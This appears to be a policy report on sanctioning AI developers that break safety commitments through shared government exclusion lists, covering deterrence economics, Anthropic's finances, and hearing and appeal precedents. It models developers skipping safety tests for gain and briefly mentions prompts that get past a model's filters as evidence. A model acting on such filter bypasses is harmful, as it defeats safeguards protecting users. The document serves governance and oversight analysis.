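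A lawsuit filed on 18 September 2026 shows that developers may not need to say much to each other before someone sues. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four subscribers to AI services accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, of illegally agreeing to slow development. The four want to represent paying subscribers across the United States, who they say would get less for their money.

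The complaint relies on the companies' public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown, and the leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed the same day. The plaintiffs also cite Amodei's statement that such coordination would need an antitrust waiver. The case concerns the pace of development rather than a boycott, and public agreement with an essay is not the same as a binding deal. But an agreement to deny a named competitor computing power or customers would be easier to recognise as a restraint on competition.

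The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency to regulate AI, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Developers could therefore lobby for a government exclusion scheme with much less legal risk than if they ran one themselves.

Companies have also sought a broad exemption from antitrust law to coordinate a slowdown, and senators tried to add an AI exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The Trump administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal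 exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already leaves companies considerable room for joint safety work.

The scheme would need to treat cloud companies with particular care, because the largest ones have a stake in who gets excluded. Google sells its own frontier models, and Amazon and Microsoft have invested in developers that compete with Larch. If the three agreed to refuse Larch computing power, they would be helping their own businesses as well as punishing a breach. A binding government order would greatly reduce their antitrust risk, because each would be obeying the law rather than an agreement with its competitors. They might still need to share information to catch a customer that splits a training run between them, and Egan and Heim recommended that the US government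 publish antitrust guidance on such sharing.

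## Would exclusion cost a developer enough to deter a breach?

A developer has a financial reason to keep its safety commitments only if it expects exclusion to cost more than a breach would earn. Economists have analyzed this trade-off for firms that bribe officials, and much of their reasoning also applies here.

### When debarment deters bribery

Auriol and Soreide model a public buyer that repeatedly makes the same kind of purchase from a fixed group of firms. Each time, an official can either hold an open tender or give the contract to one firm without competition. Each firm's cost of supplying one unit varies randomly between 0 and 1. A firm that faces no competition charges the top price of 1 and makes an average profit of 0.5 per unit. In a tender, each firm's expected profit per unit, allowing for the times it loses, is about 0.17 with two firms and below 0.01 with ten. A firm may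 therefore bribe the official to skip the tender.

If the authorities detect the bribe, they debar the firm permanently. The threat deters bribery when

δ ≥ [N(N + 1) − 2] / [N(N + 1) − 2 + q(2ν + (N + 1)D)]

where:

- δ is the discount factor, or what a dollar of profit in the next round is worth to the firm today (at 0.9, it is worth 90 cents);
- N is the number of firms;
- q is the chance that the authorities detect a bribe;
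- ν is the chance, in each round, that the official has a contract worth paying a bribe for;
- D is the volume of other public contracts relative to those open to bribery.

The table gives the lowest δ at which debarment works. It uses illustrative values of ν = 0.5 and D = 0.4, except in the last column, where D = 2.

| Number of firms | 20% chance of detection | 50% chance of detection | 20% chance, with five times as much other public business |
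|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

A firm with a discount factor of 0.95 and one competitor stays honest even if the authorities detect only a fifth of bribes. With four competitors, it stays honest only if detection improves or debarment takes away much more of its business. With nine, neither change is enough, because honest bidding in a crowded market earns so little that the firm has almost nothing to lose. The last column shows the case for cross-debarment, which also puts a firm's business with other buyers at risk.

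Deterrence therefore works best where losing a supplier would hurt the buyer most. In the model, a tender among four firms produces an average price of 0.40, and debarring one of them raises it to 0.50. The remaining firms can also collude more easily because fewer of them have to agree, and if they succeed, the price rises to 1. If the buyer then debars the whole cartel, it has no suppliers left. Auriol and Soreide would debar only the firm that gained from the rigged contract, which they argue deters collusion just as well.

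They also warn that debarment can discourage confessions. Competition authorities often spare a cartel member that gives evidence against the others, but they cannot protect it from debarment by a procurement agency. An AI developer that expected to be excluded over an incident it reported would have a similar reason to stay silent, and regulators would detect fewer breaches.

Few companies make frontier models, which favours deterrence. But most of their customers are private, so these developers may not care much about future public contracts. The deterrence model also assumes that debarment is permanent and that a debarred firm cannot return under another name, so a test for AI developers needs to allow for temporary exclusion and evasion.

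### A simple test

Exclusion should deter a developer that cares only about profit when

p(1 − e)sπ(1 − δᵀ)/(1 − δ) > g

where:

- p is the chance that a breach leads to exclusion;
- e is the share of lost sales that the developer recovers through evasion;
- s is the share of its profit that the exclusion puts at risk;
- π is its yearly profit;
- δ is its discount factor, now measured over a year;
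- T is the number of years the exclusion lasts;
- g is what the developer gains from the breach.

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer makes $10 billion a year in profit and would gain $2 billion by skipping a test. Governments have a 50% chance of catching and excluding it, the exclusion lasts three years, evasion recovers a fifth of the lost sales, and the discount factor is 0.9. Three years of losses are then worth 2.71 times one year's loss at present value (1 + 0.9 + 0.81). If the exclusion affects 5% of profit, the expected loss is $0.54 billion, so the breach is still profitable. The expected loss matches the gain when the exclusion affects about 18% of profit, and reaches $4.34 billion at 40%.

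The next table starts from a share of 20%, which gives an expected loss of $2.17 billion, and changes one input at a time.

| Input and starting value | Less favourable to deterrence | More favourable to deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| Share of profit at risk, 20% | 5%: $0.54 billion | 40%: $4.34 billion |
| Chance of exclusion, 50% | 10%: $0.43 billion | 90%: $3.90 billion |
| Length, 3 years | 1 year: $0.80 billion | 10 years: $5.21 billion |
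| Sales recovered by evasion, 20% | 80%: $0.54 billion | None: $2.71 billion |
| Discount factor, 0.9 | 0.8: $1.95 billion | 0.95: $2.28 billion |

The discount factor hardly matters over three years. The share of profit at risk and the chance of exclusion matter most, and a longer exclusion cannot always make up for a small share. If only 5% of profit is at risk, even permanent exclusion has an expected cost of $2 billion, the same as the gain from a breach.

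### What Anthropic could lose

Anthropic's accounts, published before it sold shares to the public in November 2026, can replace some of these inputs. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion. The company made an operating loss of $567 million but, excluding stock-based pay and charitable donations, an adjusted profit of 15% of revenue. At that rate, the adjusted profit would be about $10 billion a year, the same as in the example.

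Losing a customer would, however, cost a developer more than its average profit on that customer, because most of its expenses would remain. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving customers who paid it $16.3 billion. Losing a dollar of sales would therefore have saved it about 15 cents at most. Anthropic must also pay cloud companies much of what it has promised them even if demand falls, and many of its customers can leave at short notice.

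On this basis, Anthropic would lose 85 cents of profit for each dollar of lost sales, and its yearly profit in the formula would be about $58 billion at third-quarter rates. An exclusion that affected just over 3% of its business would then outweigh a $2 billion gain, compared with 18% in the example, so the choice of profit measure can change whether exclusion would deter a breach.

The real figure probably lies between $10 billion and $58 billion. Anthropic was so short of computing in the third quarter that it bought $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity, according to *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra. If it lost a few customers, it could rent less or serve others. It would struggle to do that if it lost 40% of its sales, because it had $69.8 billion in payments due over the following 12 months.

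A developer could also gain more than $2 billion from a breach. Anthropic's revenue grew by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters. A developer that achieved similar growth a month earlier would take in about $1.8 billion more in the next quarter, and it might keep some of that advantage afterwards.

Even a large exclusion would be unlikely to bankrupt Anthropic, which had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Anthropic (2026) then announced that investors had bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for a total of $93.5 billion, though part of that money may have gone to existing shareholders. Smaller developers have smaller reserves and might fear exclusion more than the formula implies.

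### How much business is at risk?

The share of profit at risk depends largely on whether an exclusion also affects sales to customers other than the government. When the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026, the company's finance chief, Krishna Rao, told a court that the government's actions could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. His estimate allowed for the possibility that customers would read the restrictions broadly. domain-b's *Anthropic sues to block Pentagon blacklist, warns of multibillion-dollar revenue collapse* reported that he feared the company would lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other firms that rely on the Pentagon's approval.

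If "multiple billions" meant $2 billion to $5 billion, the loss would equal 6% to 15% of the $33.2 billion that Anthropic took in during the first nine months of the year. Rao was trying to get the designation overturned, so he had a reason to emphasise the danger. Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters, even though in May it still could not enter new defence contracts, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). It might have grown faster without the designation, but losing one large public buyer did not stop its rapid growth.

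Losing a few big private customers could hurt a developer more than losing the government. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, though none provided more than 10%. In 2025, two customers provided 12% each. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026) repeats some investors' guess that these were the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot. GitHub belongs to Microsoft, which is a defence contractor. If governments made their contractors choose between public work and a developer's models, the developer could lose a customer of that size even if the customer had no complaint about the developer.

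The developer could lose its suppliers in the same way. Anthropic has promised to pay Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI at least $389.9 billion for computing, and all four companies or their affiliates also work for the US government. If the Pentagon had enforced Defense Secretary Hegseth's original ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, nearly all of Anthropic's business would have been at risk. The wording of an order can therefore matter more than the size of the public budget behind it.

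A ban would affect other developers differently. Google earns most of its money from advertising, so a ban on its AI models alone would affect a small part of its profit, while a ban on all its products would be very costly for both sides. Mistral presents itself to European governments as a home-grown alternative to American suppliers, and probably has a larger share of its business at risk in Europe.

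If a coalition debarred a developer only from direct public contracts, a revenue loss of 5% seems a more realistic guess than 40%. To reach 40%, the coalition would probably have to extend the ban to contractors' use of the model or close whole markets to the developer. By comparison, Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue comes from customers who break its usage policy or commercial terms, so it could lose about that much by fully enforcing its own rules.

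### Would a lead in AI be worth more?

A developer might accept all these losses to get ahead of its competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless it manages to "close the loop" by having its AI systems take over the work of improving AI. A company that believed this would have much more at stake than a few months of extra sales.

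Anthropic's shareholders might also gain more from a breach than they would lose from exclusion. Sacra values the company at $1.5 trillion. If skipping a test raised that by 1%, shareholders would gain $15 billion, which is more than three times the $4.34 billion expected loss in the example and more than any realistic ban on public contracts would cost them.

Managers may also have aims other than profit. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must by law balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people affected by its conduct and the responsible development of AI. That duty could make its managers less willing to break a safety promise than the formula assumes. But managers who thought the world would be safer if their company led AI development could use the same duty to justify a shortcut, and losing sales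 might not change their minds.

The objection is weaker for an ordinary breach, because a single skipped test would rarely decide the race. Exclusion can also help the developer's competitors. When the Pentagon moved against Anthropic, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic's AI Business* noted that OpenAI, Google and xAI had a chance to take over Anthropic's government work. A developer that cares most about its lead should mind losing customers to rivals, even if it can afford the lost revenue.

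Where the lead is the motive, governments would do better to remove it than to increase the financial penalty. They could keep an untested model off the market until the developer finished the tests, or limit the computing the developer could use to train its next model. If the delay were as long as the time saved by skipping the tests, the developer would have gained little from the breach.

The Commerce Department's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 offers some support for this approach. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions to a similar order. Ten days later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The timing fits his prediction, although OpenAI may have had other reasons. Linthicum also called such orders inefficient and thought they could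 have a "chilling effect" on research.

### Suppliers too important to exclude

The formula treats the chance of exclusion as separate from its severity, but governments may hesitate to impose a penalty that would also hurt them. Auriol and Soreide cite a 2014 OECD report in which only two of 427 foreign bribery cases had led to debarment. If AI developers faced the same odds, their expected loss would fall from $4.34 billion to about $41 million, and the threat of exclusion would do little to deter them. The comparison is rough because some governments had no working debarment system and others settled cases in other ways.

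The German engineering group Siemens shows how a large supplier can negotiate a lighter penalty. In July 2009 it settled a corruption case with the World Bank by promising $100 million for anti-corruption work over 15 years. The Bank debarred Siemens's Russian subsidiary for up to four years, and the rest of the group agreed not to bid for Bank projects for two. The payments averaged less than $7 million a year for a company with annual revenue of about €77 billion, but Siemens also gave up real business by staying out of Bank projects.

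In Norway, the prospect of several exclusions at once helped a company avoid a criminal conviction. A lower court had found the engineering firm Norconsult guilty of bribery in Tanzania. When the case reached the Supreme Court in 2013, the judges considered that a conviction could bar the firm from Norwegian public contracts on top of a World Bank debarment. They thought the combined consequences unreasonable and did not hold the company criminally liable, although they held two employees personally liable. If one coalition member's exclusion automatically applied in all the others, members' regulators and courts might likewise be more reluctant to find a breach.

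Brazil had an even harder choice after investigators uncovered bribery and price-fixing among suppliers to the state oil company Petrobras in 2014. Its procurement rules required it to debar every company in the cartel, including several of the country's largest builders. The government still needed roads and other construction work, so it looked for exemptions. Auriol and Soreide warn that such exemptions let powerful firms escape penalties that weak firms still face. In AI, a small developer could lose its public contracts for a late incident report while a larger one kept them after a worse breach because too many ministries used its models.

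A government can exclude a developer it depends on. The Pentagon cut off Anthropic while relying on Claude in its classified systems, though it initially allowed 180 days to remove it. A government that used a developer's models in hospitals and tax collection as well as defence would find this harder.

Narrower measures are more credible because governments can tolerate the consequences of imposing them. Suppose a three-year exclusion would put 40% of a developer's profit at risk, but would alarm ministries so much that there was only a 10% chance they would impose it. With the other inputs unchanged, the developer's expected loss would be $0.87 billion. If a ban on new contracts put only 15% at risk but had an 80% chance of being imposed, the expected loss would be $2.6 billion. Only the ban on new contracts would therefore deter a breach worth $2 billion to the developer.

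American law may push agencies toward less intrusive measures anyway. In court in May 2026, Anthropic's lawyer Kelly Dunbar argued that the Pentagon could simply have stopped doing business with the company, and that Congress required agencies to consider such measures first. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, replied that the Pentagon chose the designation because it needed to act quickly.

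Letting the developer end its ban by completing the missing test would also help, since a ministry may more readily accept losing a supplier for a year than indefinitely. But without a long enough minimum term, the developer might end the narrower ban after one year, which would cut the expected loss from $2.6 billion to $0.96 billion and make the breach profitable again.

Governments can also make exclusion more likely by changing who decides. Auriol and Soreide would have competition authorities decide on debarment instead of procurement agencies, which may want to keep a supplier or may have taken its bribes. For AI, an independent regulator could make the decision. It would still face pressure not to debar a developer whose model a ministry could not replace, so governments would need to keep a second supplier's model ready for their most important systems. That would cost more in normal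 times, but the ministry could then switch from either supplier to the other without waiting months for a new system.

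## What hearing and appeal should an excluded firm get?

A regulator's mistake does more harm when other governments copy it. The other members of a shared scheme do not re-examine the facts, so they would not notice if the first regulator had misread a test log or confused two versions of a model. The firm would lose business in every member country and have only one place to get the mistake corrected.

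Suppose that 5% of a regulator's findings are wrong and that an appeal would correct half of those. Larch, the invented developer, makes $30 million a year from each government. If one government debars it for a year, the chance to appeal saves Larch an average of $0.75 million (5% × 50% × $30 million). If eight governments do, the average saving is $6 million. An appeal that costs $2 million to run would be hard to justify in the first case and easy in the second. US courts make a similar comparison to decide how much process the Constitution requires, using a 1976 Supreme Court test that weighs the firm's interest, the risk of error and the value of extra safeguards against the burden on the government.

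### Two levels of review at the World Bank

The World Bank has more experience of this than any other member of the Cross-Debarment Agreement. Its cases go through five steps:

1. The Bank's investigators send their evidence to the chief suspension and debarment officer, who works separately from them.
2. If the evidence is sufficient, the officer sends the firm a notice containing the accusations, the evidence and a recommended penalty. If that penalty is a debarment of at least six months, the firm immediately becomes ineligible for new contracts while the case continues.
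3. The firm has 30 days to send a written explanation, and the officer can then reduce the penalty or withdraw the case.
4. The firm has 90 days from the notice to appeal to the Sanctions Board. If it does nothing, the recommended penalty takes effect.
5. The Sanctions Board considers the whole case afresh, sometimes after a hearing, and decides whether misconduct was more likely than not. It can set a lighter or a heavier penalty than the officer recommended.

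The World Bank's Sanctions Board was first made up of Bank staff and now consists entirely of outsiders, according to the Bank's *Setting the Standard for a Fair, Efficient and Independent Tribunal* (2023). The board has published the full reasoning behind its decisions since 2012.

Most World Bank cases never reach the Sanctions Board. Between fiscal 2007 and fiscal 2025, the bank sanctioned 850 firms and people over projects in the public sector. Of these, 425 did not contest the officer's recommendation, 263 settled and 162 went to a Sanctions Board decision. None of the 28 debarments in fiscal 2025 came from the board, which cleared two firms and one person that year. The other development banks therefore mostly enforce decisions that no appeal body has examined. Many of the firms that did not contest were probably guilty, but a small contractor might also give up because a lawyer would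 cost more than the contracts are worth.

Firms that do reply sometimes benefit. The officer received 195 explanations over the same period, reduced the recommended penalty in 40 cases and withdrew four altogether. That is a success rate of 23%, although firms with a good defence were presumably more likely to reply.

An appeal takes about ten months on average, roughly six for written submissions and any hearing and four for the decision. Cases with a hearing take about eleven months. This would be far too slow for AI. Larch's debarment had a minimum term of nine months, so it could have ended before the board ruled on whether Larch deserved it.

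The board's decisions are final, and it reconsiders them only in rare cases, such as a clerical error or decisive new evidence. A firm can also ask the board to review later decisions, such as a finding that it is the successor of a debarred company. If the Bank's compliance officer refuses to release a firm from its sanction, the firm has to show that the refusal was arbitrary. The board decided only six of these less common cases in ten years.

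Firms might also worry that the Bank treats some countries more harshly than others, and its figures allow a rough check. Of the 850 parties, 87 came from China, 52 from India and 51 from Nigeria, compared with 19 each from Germany and the United States. These totals are hard to interpret without the number of contracts each country's firms sought. Penalty lengths are a better guide because they cover only parties that the Bank has already decided to debar. In fiscal 2025, minimum terms averaged 28 months for the five Chinese firms and 29 months for the other 23 parties. These averages show no sign of bias, but five firms are too few to rule it out, and their offences differed.

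The Bank may be more lenient with organisations that can afford to reform. After a fraud case that year, it let the Indian arm of IQVIA, a multinational health-data company, stay eligible if it met certain conditions and paid $200,000. A Dutch charity got a similar reprieve, but a family building firm might struggle to meet such terms.

### Why debarred firms can rarely sue the banks

A firm that loses before the Sanctions Board usually can't challenge the decision in court, because treaties and national laws protect the development banks from most lawsuits. The US Supreme Court narrowed this immunity in 2019, in a case about a power plant in India. It held that international organisations have no more protection than foreign governments, which people can sue over commercial activities. But a debarred firm would have to persuade a judge that debarment is a commercial act, and the World Bank's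 founding treaty gives the Bank some separate protection.

The World Bank and the courts can reach very different outcomes, as the debarment of the Canadian construction firm SNC-Lavalin shows. Canada prosecuted three men over alleged bribery connected with the company's bid in Bangladesh. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Canada refused to make the Bank give its investigators' files to the defence. The next year an Ontario judge threw out the wiretap evidence, describing the tips behind it as "speculation, gossip and rumour", and acquitted the men.

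The acquittals did not end the company's debarment. They also do not prove that the Bank was wrong, since SNC-Lavalin had accepted the debarment in a settlement that also covered Cambodia, and a criminal court requires much stronger proof. But no other bank had a duty to re-examine the case.

### Challenging a government's list

Governments do not have this immunity in their own courts, so a coalition that debarred AI developers should expect lawsuits. Judges' powers would vary by country.

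A company on the US Entity List can ask the committee that listed it to reverse the decision, but it can expect little help from the courts. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts these decisions from the ordinary rules of judicial review, so a court cannot overturn a listing because the reasons are poor or the evidence is thin. The company has to argue that the Commerce Department exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution, and a foreign company with no presence in the United States generally has no constitutional rights. After the department listed a subsidiary of the Hong Kong clothing manufacturer Esquel over alleged forced labour in Xinjiang, the subsidiary argued that the department had exceeded its powers, but in 2022 an appeals court refused to suspend the listing.

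Britain allows a challenge before the exclusion begins. Under the Procurement Act 2023, a minister can put a supplier on a central debarment list after an investigation in which the supplier may respond. The minister must send the supplier a report with reasons and then wait eight working days, during which the supplier can ask the High Court to suspend the decision. The supplier also has 30 days to appeal, but only for a material mistake of law. A developer that thought the minister had misunderstood its test results might not be able to appeal on that basis.

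EU procurement law focuses on whether the supplier has changed. A firm that has given grounds for exclusion can offer evidence of "self-cleaning". It must show that it has paid or agreed to pay for the damage, cooperated fully with investigators, and changed its staff, organisation or technical systems enough to prevent a repeat. If the evidence is good enough, the buyer must let the firm compete. Otherwise, the buyer must give reasons for rejecting it. The main exception is a firm that a court has barred from public contracts by a final judgment. Unless a court judgment sets the period, most exclusions can last no more than three years from the event, or five from a conviction for a serious crime.

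Self-cleaning would suit AI developers, since most breaches a shared scheme would cover have an obvious remedy. But each EU buyer judges the evidence for itself. Larch might convince a ministry in Lisbon but not one in Vienna, so a coalition would do better to have one body decide for all its members.

| | Chance to respond before exclusion | Who hears a challenge | What the firm can dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
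| World Bank | Before the final debarment, but usually not before temporary suspension | Sanctions Board of outside members | Facts, rules and penalty |
| US Entity List | None | The committee that listed it; courts in narrow cases | Anything before the committee; only legal powers and constitutional rights in court |
| UK debarment list | Yes, and eight working days to seek a court order | High Court | Material mistakes of law |
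| EU procurement | Yes, including evidence of reform | National courts or review bodies | Whether the buyer followed the law, including on self-cleaning |

### The Kadi judgments on copied listings

EU judges have already ruled on whether an authority can copy another body's listing without checking it. In October 2001 a committee of the UN Security Council put Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of people it linked to al-Qaeda. The EU copied the entry and froze his assets without telling him why. EU institutions argued that they had no discretion because countries must obey the Security Council.

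The EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument in 2008. It held that the EU regulation putting the UN's decision into effect had to respect fundamental rights like any other EU law, though it did not review the UN's decision itself. Kadi could not defend himself against accusations he had never seen, and no court could review them. The judges gave the EU three months to fix this.

The European Commission then sent Kadi a summary of the UN's reasons, considered his reply and kept him on the list. He won again in 2013, after the UN had removed him from its own list. The court said one specific reason can be enough to justify a listing if the facts support it. But when the person disputes the reasons, the EU has to produce evidence for them, asking the UN for it if necessary. The EU had produced no evidence that answered Kadi's denials.

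An EU member of an AI coalition would therefore need the evidence behind a copied debarment, as well as the first regulator's decision, to defend it. A court might demand less than it did for Kadi, because losing public contracts is milder than having assets frozen. It might also be more willing to rely on the first country's decision if the developer had already had a proper appeal there. The UN did not offer one in 2001, and the Security Council appointed an ombudsperson to review al-Qaeda listings only after Kadi's first victory.

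### What American courts required of the Pentagon

In August 2026, three Chinese companies won rulings against the Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies", which bars companies from defence contracts and some other federal funding. The most useful ruling for a debarment scheme concerns Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars. *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026), decided by the federal appeals court in Washington, held that the Pentagon should have told the company of its plan, shown it the unclassified evidence and let it reply at least in writing before the listing became final. A company is entitled to these steps when an official label both damages its reputation and takes away its right to compete for public contracts.

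The Pentagon gave two reasons for skipping these steps. The first was national security, which the court said could justify protecting secret material but not, by itself, postponing the hearing. The second was that a warning would give companies time to hide their military links by moving assets into new firms, but Garcia found no explanation of how a publicly traded company already on the list would do that. The judges did not require Hesai to say what it would have argued, because without a hearing nobody could know whether its answers would have mattered.

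The drone maker DJI had lost a similar claim before the same court four days earlier. It had argued only that the listing shut it out of its trade, which is harder to prove than the loss of a right to compete. But DJI won its claim that the Pentagon's decision was unreasonable, according to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law. The third company, the drug-services firm WuXi AppTec, persuaded a trial judge to block its listing temporarily. He found factual problems with all three of the Pentagon's reasons, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026).

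Winning did not necessarily get a company off the list. Hesai stayed on it while the Pentagon repeated the procedure, according to *禾赛、大疆诉美涉军企业清单案迎来新进展* (肖, 2026). WuXi could still end up on a separate federal list of biotechnology companies, due by 18 December 2026. The law firm Greenberg Traurig explains that the military listing is only one route onto that list. One agency's mistake can thus spread to another list even within a single government.

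### Two opposite rulings on Anthropic

After Anthropic refused to drop two limits on military use of its models, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk in March 2026 under two statutes. Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a separate court, and the courts disagreed.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on 27 August that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. Judge Rita Lin did not believe that officials feared sabotage. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had treated the company as essential to national security when he threatened to use the Defense Production Act. Just after the designation, his department was still negotiating with Anthropic and told it "we are very close here". By the time of the judgment, the government's only remaining objection specific to Anthropic was a lack of trust, which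 it linked to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

Lin also found that Anthropic should have had a hearing first, because the Pentagon had misunderstood the technology. In its four-page justification, the Pentagon warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic presented undisputed evidence that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and that the Pentagon tested each new version before installing it. The government dropped the point in court. Regulators could easily make similar mistakes about a frontier model, and the developer is often the only party able to correct them quickly.

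Anthropic remained excluded after the judgment. On 3 September a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, said the company was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). The second designation was made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and only the appeals court in Washington can review it.

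That court upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) accepted that the company's restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. It added that a dispute over an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. The majority saw no retaliation, because the Pentagon had acted over Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its support for AI regulation.

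The judges disagreed most about what counts as a supply-chain risk. The Act refers to the risk that someone may "sabotage" a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt or deny its use. The majority focused on what Anthropic did, regardless of its motives. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant deceptive and subversive acts. She objected that any contractor willing to enforce limits that the Pentagon found unreasonable would now count as a risk, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA is a technology industry group that supported Anthropic in court.

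Thayer, who supported the government, agreed with Lin that invoking national security should not end judicial review. He stressed that the military needs to be able to rely on its suppliers. That need is a good reason to end a contract but a weaker reason to skip a hearing, since the Pentagon had been arguing with Anthropic about the same terms for months.

The 2018 Act normally requires notice and a chance to respond, but an agency can delay both if an urgent security interest demands immediate action. The D.C. Circuit held that prompt notice and a fair opportunity to contest the decision afterwards were enough. Anthropic's exclusion remained in force during the case. In April the court had refused to suspend it, citing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).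 The financial harm would have been much less contained if eight governments had copied the decision.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he had skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026) that it would probably agree, because it had reversed three major pro-government rulings since 2018.

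If the ruling stands, an agency can treat a developer's refusal to remove a safety limit as a security risk. Members of a shared scheme would then have another reason to copy only findings that a developer broke a safety commitment.

### When a model may be dangerous now

A government cannot always hold a hearing first. If a released model is helping criminals break into hospitals, even a week's delay could do serious harm. The American cases allow urgent action, but the government has to show why the particular case cannot wait. Garcia's example was a seized yacht, which its owner could have sailed away if warned.

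Stopping a model and debarring a company are separate decisions, and only the first is likely to be urgent. Larch had already released its model without the outside test, so taking a month to hear its defence would not have changed what it had done. A regulator could order Larch to withdraw the model at once, hold a hearing within two weeks, and take longer to decide on debarment. A quick hearing would have helped in June 2026, when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models within hours, because experts could have tested the company's claim that weaker models could do the same things.

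A developer might use the notice to move its assets, as the Pentagon feared Hesai would. Members could prevent this without keeping the proposed debarment secret by making it bind successors from the date of the notice.

Secret evidence is a harder problem. Some of it, such as prompts that get past a model's filters, would be kept from the public but shown to the developer, who needs it to fix the model. Other evidence might have to be kept from the developer too, because it came from a spy or from an employee who fears dismissal. The Court of Justice said in Kadi's second case that judges can examine such evidence, and that the sanctioned person should get at least a summary where possible. If the authority won't show the evidence even to the judges, they must decide without it.

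British courts sometimes appoint a special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance who sees the secret evidence and argues for the excluded party. The advocate generally cannot discuss that evidence with the client, which is a serious handicap in a technical case. A lawyer might not realise that a suspicious log entry was a routine test, which one of Larch's engineers would see immediately. A government may sometimes have to accept this handicap in its own security decisions, but it would be safer not to require other members to enforce a debarment that depends mainly on evidence the developer has not seen.

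### Minimum safeguards

These precedents support eight rules for a shared scheme. The deadlines are suggestions because no existing system was designed for products that change every few months.

1. **Notice.** The developer receives the accusations and the evidence, and has 30 days to reply before any debarment.
2. **Separate roles.** The officials who investigate do not decide the case.
3. **A full appeal.** A panel of outsiders, including technical experts, can re-examine the facts as well as the law. It rules within 60 days of the appeal and publishes its reasons.
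4. **Delayed copying.** Other members start to enforce the debarment only after the panel has ruled or the time for an appeal has run out.
5. **Limited emergency orders.** An urgent order covers the dangerous model, not the whole company, and expires after 30 days unless the regulator confirms it after a hearing.
6. **Shared evidence.** Every member receives enough of the evidence to defend the debarment in its own courts.
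7. **Shared correction.** If a panel or court overturns the original decision, all the members lift the debarment within days.
8. **A way back.** The developer can offer proof of reform and can appeal if the regulator rejects it.

The fourth rule departs furthest from the development banks' practice, and it can delay enforcement by the other governments. The regulator debarred Larch on 15 September with effect from 1 October. If Larch had 30 days to appeal and the panel took another 60 to decide, the other governments would have to wait until mid-December. Larch might then appeal a hopeless case just to keep its customers longer. Members could remove most of that incentive by letting the first government's debarment begin on time and counting the nine months in every other country from the day enforcement starts there. An appeal would then delay the debarment in those countries without shortening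 it.

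## Would governments join a common exclusion list and stick to it?

A government that joins a shared exclusion scheme agrees to stop buying from suppliers because another government has excluded them. In 2010 the development banks agreed to enforce each other's exclusions, and they have largely done so, but they started with advantages that governments regulating AI would not have.

The United States, Japan, Germany, France, Britain and Canada hold shares in all five banks, so most of the governments asking one bank to trust another partly owned both. The banks had agreed on four offences before they discussed enforcing each other's decisions. They also had no companies of their own to protect. Some accused firms mattered to a shareholder, as SNC-Lavalin did to Canada, but Canada was only one owner among many.

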